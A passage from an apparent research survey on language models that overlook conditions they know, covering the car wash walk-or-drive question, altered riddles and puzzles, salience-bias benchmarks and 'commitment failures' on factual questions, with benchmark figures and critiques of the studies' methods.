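| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B's score for the coffee shop is 8.4. Its score for the car wash is 3.5 lower, which is still a strong preference for walking. The preference weakens as the distance grows, but at 1 kilometre the model would still recommend walking to the car wash.

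GPT-OSS-120B was the exception in preferring driving on all six phrasings of the car wash question in the sweep, but these correct answers are weak evidence that it reliably applies the condition. Its average shift of −2.5 is almost the same as that of Qwen3.5-27B, which got all six wrong. GPT-OSS-120B hardly prefers walking even for a coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift is enough to make it choose driving. When the errand was to replace a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away, its average shift was only −0.5, and it got two of the six phrasings wrong. It also chose to drive in only one of ten runs in Wunderlich's test, where models had to write out their reasoning.

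The correlations are limited evidence, since any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. The shift is also only roughly constant. In Qwen3-8B, it is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9 over the whole range. The car wash scores of the six models that start above zero fall below it only at a few hundred metres or more. This is stronger evidence, because a rule that the car must be there would give the same answer at any distance.

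Li and colleagues found the same overlap of curves with other cues, such as the lower price of a shop that cannot provide the service. With price, however, the models gave the condition so much weight that five of six chose correctly at every value. Whether a model gets such a question right depends on how strongly the cue favors the wrong answer and how much weight the model gives the condition.

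### Pairs that differ in one fact

To measure how common such errors are, the researchers wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. In 142 of them, an unstated condition overrules a tempting cue such as closeness or a low price. Fourteen models got 84.2% of these right on average. They did worst, at 61.5%, on presence conditions, which require some object to be at the destination. On the other four kinds of condition, such as a shop being closed or not offering the service, they averaged between 81.7% and 93.3%. On 19 scenarios written with three strengths of cue, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 84.3% with the weakest.

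These scores have a weakness, however, because a model that always answers "drive" will get the car wash question right without considering where the car is. Catching this requires a second question in which walking is correct, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. HOB contains such rewrites, but most change much more than the one fact that matters.

Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, with 100 scenarios in pairs that differ by a small edit. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the condition that the object is too heavy to carry and reverses the choice people prefer. Five people judged every version, and a scenario stayed in the set only if at least four agreed on the better choice in each. Ten models then answered each version seven times, choosing between two options.

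One option in each pair is the cautious one, such as driving, which is right only if the condition applies. Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses it when the condition applies, and p_R the probability that it still does so after the edit has removed the condition. The researchers call the difference selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that responds perfectly to the condition has p_A = 1 and p_R = 0, so S is 1. A model that always chooses the cautious option has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so S is 0, even though it would answer every question like the car wash one correctly.

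GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option 92% of the time when the condition applied and 31% of the time when it did not. Its selectivity is the difference, 0.61. Its accuracy is 92% on the original questions but about 80% over both versions, because it was right only 69% of the time when the condition did not apply.

| | p_A | p_R | S (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
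| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes when the condition applied, so it ranks first among the ten models on the usual measure. It ranks fourth on selectivity because it usually chose the cautious option in both versions of 19 of the 100 scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the only model with higher selectivity than the human raters, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The human figure is also somewhat inflated, since the same ratings were used to choose the scenarios.

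All ten models applied absent conditions more often than they missed real ones, so accuracy on the original questions overstates how well they did. Presence conditions were again the weak point. In the 16 scenarios of this kind, when the cautious option was right, GPT-5.4 chose it only 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right.

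Language models that grade answers can make the same mistake. The researchers had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of the CORE-100 answers and told it the condition each scenario was about. When the edit had removed the condition, GPT-5.4 marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers. With instructions that gave only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it graded all 480 answers in the sample correctly.

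### Did the models hold the condition?

Li and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour, and their results don't establish what happens inside the models. For example, the car wash curve may have shifted downward because the models used the fact that the car has to be at the car wash, or because the mention of washing a car made the word "drive" more likely.

Several other experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5 give more direct evidence. In one reply to Wunderlich, it wrote that driving might make sense if "you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway", and then recommended walking. Jo asked the same model the question 20 times, with a distance of 100 metres and no other instructions, and it never recommended driving. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. It evidently had the information that a car wash needs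 a car, though the follow-up question nearly states the answer.

Jo also tried to draw out the condition without mentioning it, using a short prompt that had the model work through four headings before giving its recommendation: situation, task, action and result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials. The text under "task" was mainly about the car in all 17, for instance getting it to the car wash, and mainly about the person in the three failures. The prompt contained no facts about cars, so the model must have supplied the condition itself. When Jo left out the headings and instead stated that the user was at home with the car parked in the driveway, the model answered correctly in only 6 of 20 trials.

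This is good evidence of a concept-selection failure in that model. It had the condition available, and asking it to state the task was usually enough to make it use the condition. But the experiment covers only one question and one model, and the prompt does not work on every model. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, later gave the same prompt to Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and every reply recommended walking. Across five prompts and 210 replies, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Letting it reason at length first made little difference.

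Jo also looked for signs of the answer in Qwen3-8B's activations before it appeared in the text. He used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Asked whether Qwen3-8B was going to say "walk" or "drive", the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 replies, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated texts. The 15 include five of the six replies that went on to recommend driving. This suggests that the model initially favours walking and only sometimes switches to driving. But the sample is small, and the oracle's accuracy depends heavily on how the question is phrased. When Jo tested it on passages that already contained the answer "walk", it was right 11 times out of 16 with this question and only twice with a more open one.

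A longer prompt can undo the benefit of stating the task first. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the experiment on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 100 trials with the short prompt. Jo then placed the same four headings inside the prompt of a real product that coaches people for job interviews. That prompt has more than 60 lines, including instructions such as "Lead with specifics". The model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials when the prompt contained one candidate's background and in 6 of 20 when it contained another's.

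Jo argues that the extra instructions made the model state its conclusion before it had reasoned. A reply from a separate trial fits this explanation well. It opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four headings, noted that the car has to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Most replies in the main experiment do not show this pattern, because none mentioned the condition with the first background and only 7 of 20 did with the second. The long prompt may have kept the model from identifying the condition at all. Jo did not test moving or removing the instruction about specifics, which would help to decide between these explanations.

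Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained linear probes on the activations of two open-weight models to tell prompts in which an unstated condition applied from prompts in which it did not. The probes were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. This is evidence that the models represent the condition, but the two kinds of prompt differ in wording, so a probe could do well by detecting the words even if the model never worked out what they imply.

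The researchers then replaced activations from a prompt that left the condition unstated with those from a prompt that stated it. In Qwen3-14B, this moved the score towards the right answer by 6.4, on the same logarithmic scale as in the distance sweep. In prompts where the condition did not apply, it moved the score by only 0.8, so the new activations had not simply carried over a preference for the cautious option. This shows that Qwen3-14B can use the condition when a prompt states it, but it is weaker evidence that the model had inferred the condition by itself. In GPT-OSS-20B the replacement had almost no effect, but the researchers changed only one layer, so they may have missed a layer where it would have had an effect.

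### When a model notices the problem and carries on

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term salience bias for the tendency to calculate with prominent details, such as numbers, while overlooking what the task requires. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests for plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, each with numbers that could lead a model to calculate. An answer counts as correct if it points out the problem and does not go along with the plan. Of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. These scores are a poor measure of everyday performance because the researchers selected prompts that a strong reasoning model had already failed.

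The benchmark is more useful for separating models that miss the problem from models that notice it and carry on. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went along with the plan in 44.0% of cases, and noticed it and refused in 27.1%. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the problem, but that excludes its refusals. Including them lowers the figure to about 56%.

The researchers took the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked about the same facts again without the surrounding task. More than 90% of each model's new answers were correct, so the models did have the relevant knowledge in these cases. The result does not extend to cases in which a model never mentioned the problem, which made up 31.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and about 60% of DeepSeek-R1's.

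### Prompt fixes on both versions of a question

Wu and colleagues also report that adding a single instruction, such as to check first whether the task is feasible, substantially raised scores on SaliTrap. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so an instruction that made a model more likely to call any request impossible would raise its score too. The same doubt applies to Jo's four-heading prompt, because Jo never tested it on a question where walking was correct. In the follow-up, however, all 100 correct replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, which a general bias toward driving would not explain.

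Li and colleagues tested several such prompts on both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios. In one, they asked the model to list the conditions that must hold to achieve the goal. On HOB, this prompt had raised the share of questions GPT-5.4 got right in all ten tries from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, it barely changed p_A and raised p_R by 0.05, so selectivity fell slightly.

Another prompt asked the model to break the goal down into steps or resources, much as Jo's prompt asks for the task. It raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04, the only gain that remained significant after statistical correction among 12 combinations of three prompts and four models. A third prompt told the model to imagine that the most prominent thing or place in the question was unavailable. This made DeepSeek R1 much more likely to apply conditions that were absent, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.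 Its accuracy on the original questions hardly changed, so the usual measure would not have shown this drop.

These results do not refute Jo's, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not among the four models, and those four already got most of the original questions right, which left little room for improvement. They do show that we can't learn much from a prompt's success on questions like the car wash one without also testing it on questions where the condition is absent.

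Li, Krishnan and Padman had earlier tested the same prompts on an older version of the scenarios and found that the prompts did far more harm when the condition was absent. But a language model graded those answers, and the CORE-100 grading test shows how badly such grading can go wrong. The newer figures are more reliable because a simple program identified which option each model had chosen.

### Is it a fair question?

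Some people blamed the question. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one person who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The question is odd, since anyone who wants a car washed knows it has to be brought to the car wash. A reader might reasonably suppose the car is already there, or that the user is asking about something else.

Some people get the question wrong too. Wunderlich had a survey company put it to 10,000 people, and 71.5% correctly chose to drive. GPT-5 did about as well, answering correctly in seven of ten runs. The participants had two buttons and no context, so some probably answered in haste. Still, more than a quarter chose to walk, so a single wrong answer from a model doesn't show a failing peculiar to AI.

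The question's oddness does not explain most of the errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recommended walking even when the prompt placed the car in the user's driveway. Human raters largely agreed on the right answers in CORE-100, but most of the models still had trouble with presence conditions.

Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said the models that fail are typically small or have extended reasoning switched off. Some of the evidence supports him. In Wunderlich's test, the reasoning version of Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten, while the non-reasoning version was never right. But extended reasoning hardly helped Qwen3-8B.

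More recent models answer the original question correctly. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 all chose driving and explained that the car has to be there. Opper got the same answer from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 in another round on the same site. However, each model answered only once, and the question is now famous. Claude Fable 5 called it "a classic trick question", and Marina Danilevsky, another scientist at IBM, said that the example no longer works because models have learned it. A better test would use unfamiliar questions that also depend on something being present, along with versions in which walking is correct, like the altered riddles in the next section.

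## Riddles altered so that the literal answer is correct

In the car wash question, models overlook an unstated condition. They often make the opposite mistake when a riddle is altered so that the literal answer is correct, and look for a trick that isn't there. For example, in a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse's name. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday.

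In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the literal answer became correct. In the altered cowboy riddle, for example, the cowboy arrives on Sunday and stays one night. They asked nine models all 60 questions, original and altered, ten times each, for a total of 5,400 responses. They requested one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses, and its grades agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 of them. The researchers also had 100 people answer six questions each, on paper and without a time limit.

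### Opposite results for models and people

The models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the genuine riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from using wordplay or some other inventive reading that the question didn't call for. The models did respond somewhat to the changed words, using inventive readings in 82.7% of their answers to genuine riddles and 49.7% of their answers to altered ones. For people, the figures were 63.3% and 11.6%.

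| Model | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Genuine riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
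| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted best to the altered riddles, by a wide margin. Newer or larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the genuine riddles but lowest on the altered ones, where the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the older GPT-4.1 on both kinds.

The comparison between people and models is uneven because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle but could not do the same for the models, which had probably been trained on most of these riddles. People who know a solution tend to reuse it where it doesn't fit, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), an earlier collection of altered riddles, compares models' errors to this effect. People who knew the original riddles well might therefore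 have made the same mistakes as the models more often.

### What the models remembered

To test how well each model remembered the original riddles, the researchers gave it the first 40% of each riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the real text, and counted 0.8 or more as almost word for word. All nine models reached 0.8 on the riddle about something that speaks without a mouth and hears without ears (an echo).

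The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for original riddles and by 0.76 for altered ones. For example, that increase would raise an 85% chance of solving an original riddle to 89% and lower a 50% chance of solving an altered one to 43%.

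These effects run in opposite directions, which is good evidence that training on the original riddle causes some of the errors. If models simply recalled easier riddles better, recall should have gone with higher accuracy on both versions. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, seeing a riddle many times in training raises the prior of its trick answer. But memory is not the only factor, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recalled the same share of riddles but scored 51 points apart on the altered ones.

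### Is it reasonable to expect a trick?

A person who asks "How is this possible?" about an ordinary weekend visit probably has a trick in mind. Nine of the 30 altered riddles end with a question like this. The researchers do not report results for these nine separately, so the effect of the wording is unknown. However, their main scoring allowed some inventive answers that fit the facts. For example, a model could say that the cowboy's horse was called Sunday and still be marked correct, because a horse of that name can leave on a Monday.

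Expecting a trick may also be rational if nearly every text that reads like a riddle contains one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that it makes no difference whether we call this pattern matching or rational inference, because either way the models do not check whether the content calls for a trick. That claim is too strong, since the models used far fewer inventive readings on the altered riddles. Still, the frequency of tricks justifies only looking for one, not giving an answer that contradicts the question. One riddle asks which of three doors is safest, and the answer is the one with a lion that hasn't eaten for three years, because the lion must be dead. In the altered version, the lion hasn't eaten for three days and another door leads to an empty room, so the empty room is the safer choice however common tricks are in the training data.

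### The same logic in unfamiliar words

The altered riddles are so easy that the models could presumably solve them, but Fascendini and colleagues did not test this directly. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did, using a similar set of 97 puzzles in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. They cannot, and proving it takes some mathematics. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

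Changes like this lowered every model's accuracy. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6% on the originals to 74.2% on the easy versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%. Of the 39 easy puzzles that o1 got wrong, it answered 22 with a solution nearly identical to that of the original puzzle. Those answers would have been right for the original puzzles, so they point more to a competing concept than to a general tendency toward wordplay.

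For 64 of the easy puzzles, the researchers also wrote versions that kept the logic but changed the setting. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. Every model did better on these versions. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. The models could therefore follow the logic of some puzzles whose familiar wording had misled them. Language models produced the new versions and may have made them clearer, which could account for some of the gain. Many answers were still wrong in the new setting, and those errors are not good evidence of a concept-selection failure.

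### With reasoning switched on

Fascendini and colleagues state that none of their nine models used extended reasoning, though they explicitly turned it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the others on default settings. Their results therefore don't show how the same models would do if they used extended reasoning to check a first idea, and the evidence from other models is mixed.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and compared a "thinking" with a "non-thinking" model from each of three companies. The thinking model scored higher in every pair, with 59.7% against 29.5% for OpenAI, 58.4% against 48.3% for Google and 54.4% against 46.3% for Anthropic. But each pair consists of two different models. OpenAI's, o3 and GPT-4o, differ in much more than whether they reason first. The thinking models also did worse on some puzzles. Google's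 missed 18 that its counterpart solved, though it solved 33 that its counterpart missed.

A fairer test switches reasoning on and off in the same model, as Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) did in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. On 80 altered puzzles, reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 67.7% to 37.2% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 73.3% to 52.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 66%. The puzzles are variations on only ten ideas, so a few well-known originals could strongly affect these figures.

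Jang and colleagues also distinguished cases where a model misunderstood a puzzle from cases where it understood the puzzle but solved a different one. They had a language model judge, from the first 15 paragraphs of each response, whether the response took account of the altered conditions. Qwen3-32B's responses did so 96.3% of the time with reasoning on and 84.2% with it off. Yet among the responses that did, only 38.3% were correct with reasoning on, compared with 74.3% with it off. In one case, a puzzle described a pair of rabbits as "permanently infertile", so their number could never grow. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and worked out the Fibonacci sequence of growing rabbit families. In another, a model was told that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, but treated this as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

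These are some of the clearest concept-selection failures among the altered puzzles, because the models registered the condition and then gave a reason to disregard it. It is hard to see how anyone could type by accident that a puzzle is not the Tower of Hanoi, though a typing error can be a sensible guess when someone slightly misquotes a famous riddle.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes similar behaviour on questions that open like the Birthday Paradox, a well-known problem about shared birthdays in a group, but ask only how many rooms there are (one). Models typically began their reasoning by noting the resemblance to the paradox. On simple counting tasks with distracting information, most models became less accurate as they reasoned longer.

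Cutting the reasoning short is a poor remedy. Jang and colleagues tried it on competition mathematics problems that they had altered by adding unusual conditions. Stopping Qwen3-32B early raised its accuracy on the altered problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered it on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%.

### What prompts repair

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prompted models to read each puzzle twice, solve it step by step and check the answer, without using memorised solutions or assuming anything the puzzle did not state. With this prompt, the accuracy of five small open models on altered puzzles rose by between 4.7 and 10.1 percentage points. The most accurate, a Qwen model, went from 49.7% to 56.4%. As with the car wash prompts, gains on altered puzzles alone do not show that the models became better at telling them from the originals.

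Jang and colleagues tested hints on both the original and the altered competition problems. Their most successful hint raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered problems from 29.6% to 42.7% without lowering it on the originals, but most of the gap between the two versions remained. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), which tested models on subtly altered school problems in Chinese, reports that neither extra instructions nor worked examples fixed the failure.

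The wording of the puzzles may partly explain some of the remaining errors. In one variant from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely a head-on collision is. The expected answer is zero, since all the ants walk the same way. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the original puzzle's answer of 3/4, and one wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The phrase is odd enough that a careful person might read it that way too.

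### Sentence patterns as cues

Fascendini and colleagues do not know which features of a riddle make a model look for a trick. Grammar is one candidate, because the altered riddles keep most of the original sentence structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues studied whether models associate a sequence of parts of speech, which they call a syntactic template, with a subject area. In one example, a model that answers "France" when asked where Paris is located also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern but no meaning.

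To study this under controlled conditions, they trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 facts and gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern. Facts about countries always appeared in one pattern, for example, and facts about genres in another. They then tested the models with the original pattern, with key words replaced, and with a pattern from another type of fact. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored as follows:

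| Test sentence | Usual pattern | Pattern from another type of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Words replaced at random | 13% | 24% |

Reversing the meaning with antonyms made no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same, but when the pattern changed, the model lost more than half its correct answers. The model had learned the facts but often failed to produce them in a different kind of sentence. The effect persisted in larger models and after instruction tuning (training to follow requests). However, random words usually stopped the model from giving the learned answer, so the nonsense question about Paris is an extreme case.

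It is also debatable whether the models were wrong to rely on the pattern. Shaib and colleagues deliberately made every sentence vague, saying only that one thing had some association with another. The wording didn't show whether a sentence was about a country or a genre, so the pattern was one of the few clues. The experiment shows that models can learn to depend on grammar, but not that they do so when the words make the question clear.

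Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models such as GPT-4o, but the evidence there is weaker. They counted a pattern as familiar to a model if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it did not. One would expect this sorting alone to produce lower scores on reworded versions of the "unfamiliar" patterns. The researchers call the GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know what OpenAI trained the model on. They did not test reasoning models, but Zewe reports for MIT News that they are interested in doing so.

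## Factual errors when the right answer was available

Models trained on fixed sentence patterns often failed to produce learned facts when the pattern changed. The same may happen with ordinary factual questions, but outsiders rarely know which facts a released model has learned. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence by examining how often a model that answered wrongly had given the right answer a substantial probability just before it answered.

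### The first token of an answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, it adds the most probable token to the text and repeats. The first token of a short answer matters a great deal because the rest has to continue from it.

One answer can begin with several different tokens. Saint Basil's Cathedral, for instance, has accepted names that start with "Saint", "St" or "C". Yeom and colleagues therefore measure the support for an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that can begin it:

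P_mass(answer) = sum of P(token | question) over all tokens that can begin an accepted name

In the cathedral example, "Saint" has a probability of 0.244, "St" 0.115 and "C" 0.131. These add up to 0.490, but the published total is 0.501, presumably because it includes rarer spellings. The token "Mos", as in "Moscow", has a probability of 0.312. Greedy decoding picks the single most probable token, so the model outputs "Mos" and answers wrongly, even though the tokens that fit the right answer have a higher total probability.

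The researchers call a wrong answer a commitment failure if P_mass for the right answer was at least 0.2.

### More commitment failures, fewer errors

Nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families answered 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two standard collections of factual questions, without any sources to consult. A program compared each answer with a list of accepted names and marked it wrong if none matched.

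| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Share of wrong answers | Share of all questions with P_mass ≥ 0.2 that the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 | 16% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2,671 | 466 | 17% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2,262 | 589 | 26% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 667 | 32% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 | 41% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 | 16% | 50% |
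| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,054 | 577 | 28% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 657 | 33% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 | 47% | 38% |

Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models "misfire more often on what they know". This is true of the counts, with 780 commitment failures for Llama-3.1-70B and 401 for Llama-3.2-1B. But the larger model gave the right answer a P_mass of at least 0.2 on far more questions, 2,068 compared with 804, and it got a smaller share of those questions wrong, as the last column shows. Commitment failures make up a larger share of its errors partly because it made fewer other errors, 879 compared with 2,158.

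Commitment failures also make up a growing share of errors as models get larger when the threshold is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.4, so the choice of 0.2 does not explain the trend. Compression might explain part of it in the Qwen family. The researchers give conflicting descriptions of whether they compressed the four smaller Qwen models to 4 bits per parameter, which can lower accuracy. The 72B model also belongs to an older generation. However, the Llama models show the same trend, and nothing suggests that the researchers compressed them.

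### Adam Smith and Adam Levine

In about 80% of commitment failures, the model's first token fit the right answer, but the rest of its answer did not. For example, the model might answer "Adam Levine" when the right answer is Adam Smith. P_mass counts all the probability of "Adam" as support for Adam Smith, even if nearly all of it comes from answers like "Adam Levine". These cases are therefore weak evidence that the model held the right answer.

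Some of them may not be errors. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, about 80% of these answers matched an accepted name for at least two tokens. Yeom and colleagues give the example of a model answering "George Washington Carver" when the answer is George Washington, but the usual matching program, which looks for an accepted name anywhere in the answer, would mark this as correct. A right answer in slightly different words, however, could match the first two tokens and still be marked wrong.

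Other results also suggest that string matching understates models' accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B answered 32.8% of the questions correctly when graded by string matching. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the judge, and the same model scored 63.5% on TriviaQA and 30.2% on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open. Differences in prompts and in the choice of questions could account for some of this gap.

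Commitment failures are better evidence under the stricter definition, which requires that the model's first token fit no accepted name. These make up between 2.9% and 10.2% of all errors, including 170 of the 1,659 errors in Llama-3.1-70B. Even here, a token's probability may be split among several names, since "Saint" could also begin Saint Petersburg and many names start with "C".

The cathedral example is also unusual for a large model. In the stricter cases from Qwen2.5-72B, the wrong token was typically 1.65 times as probable as all the right first tokens together. Adding up the probabilities of the right answer's different spellings before choosing would have corrected only 1.8% of these cases, and 2.4% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Few of these errors therefore occurred because the right answer's probability was split among several spellings.

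A model in this position may be uncertain. Yeom and colleagues describe the stricter failures of Qwen3.5-9B as having similar support to its correct answers with a P_mass of at least 0.2, but the average P_mass was about 0.26 for the failures and 0.79 for those correct answers. Across all questions, accuracy rose steadily with P_mass, as expected if P_mass measures how likely the model is to be right. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.26 has some information about it, but holds it in a much weaker sense than a model that can state it reliably.

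The reported results for longer answers are too inconsistent to rely on. For wrong responses that Qwen3.5-9B gave in full sentences, the main text reports an average P_mass of 0.77 for the right answer at the decisive token, but an appendix describes it as close to zero.

### What instruction tuning changes

The researchers ran the same test on the base version of each model, which has had no instruction tuning. Commitment failures also became a larger share of errors in the base Llama models, from 18% in the smallest to 40% in the largest. In Qwen2.5-72B, the share was 42% for the base version and 41% for the tuned one. Instruction tuning is therefore not needed for the rise with size. (The smaller Qwen base models usually began with a blank line, so their first token reveals little about their answers.)

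The models differ in how strongly they favour the wrong token. In the stricter cases, its average probability rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the tuned Llama models. In base models, it stayed near 0.3 at every size.

Changing the threshold for a commitment failure shows the same difference. At 0.1, the share is 54.9% for the base version of Qwen2.5-72B and 44.3% for the tuned version. At 0.4, the order reverses, with 27.4% for the base version and 35.6% for the tuned one. We would expect this if the base model spreads its probability over several answers and the tuned model concentrates it on a few. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes a model commit more firmly to both right and wrong answers.

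Studies of calibration support this. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models of all sizes are well calibrated when they answer directly, and that later training can break this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models with their base versions and reports that instruction tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7% but calibration error by 13.1%. The comparison covers everything developers did to the models after the initial training, so we can't tell from it which training step made them overconfident.

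### Supplying the first letter

A more direct way to test whether a model holds an answer is to give it the beginning and see if it can finish. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) did this with 16 models in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, using only questions whose answers have at least two tokens. When they supplied the right first token, between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers became right. In all but the three weakest models, the share was 40% to 50%, with no decline in the largest. A language model graded the answers, which avoids most of the problems with string matching.

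But the first token is also a clue. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. The researchers gave four of the models two different starts for each question, one right and one wrong. Both fit the type of answer, and the model had assigned them about equal probability. The models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests that they had some knowledge of the right answer, though the effect is modest. They were usually even more confident when continuing their own wrong start, which helps explain why they rarely find the right answer unaided.

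Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six models definitions and asked for the word. One definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations without seeking input or collaboration from others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. When given four options that included the right word, "unilateralism", the model chose it every time. The model also produced the right word in all 20 attempts when told that it began with "u", but never when given a wrong letter or in 20 new attempts without a hint. The model could evidently match the definition to the right word, but it applied a related concept instead.

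This case is unusually clear, but the pattern is common. Each of the six models never produced between 15% and 29% of the English words in 21 attempts. The models recognised most of these words among four options, and giving them the correct first letter raised the rate at which they produced the words by 50 percentage points, compared with further attempts without the letter. Xia and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the letter helped the models recall a word or merely narrowed their search for one that fitted.

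### Facts stored but not recalled

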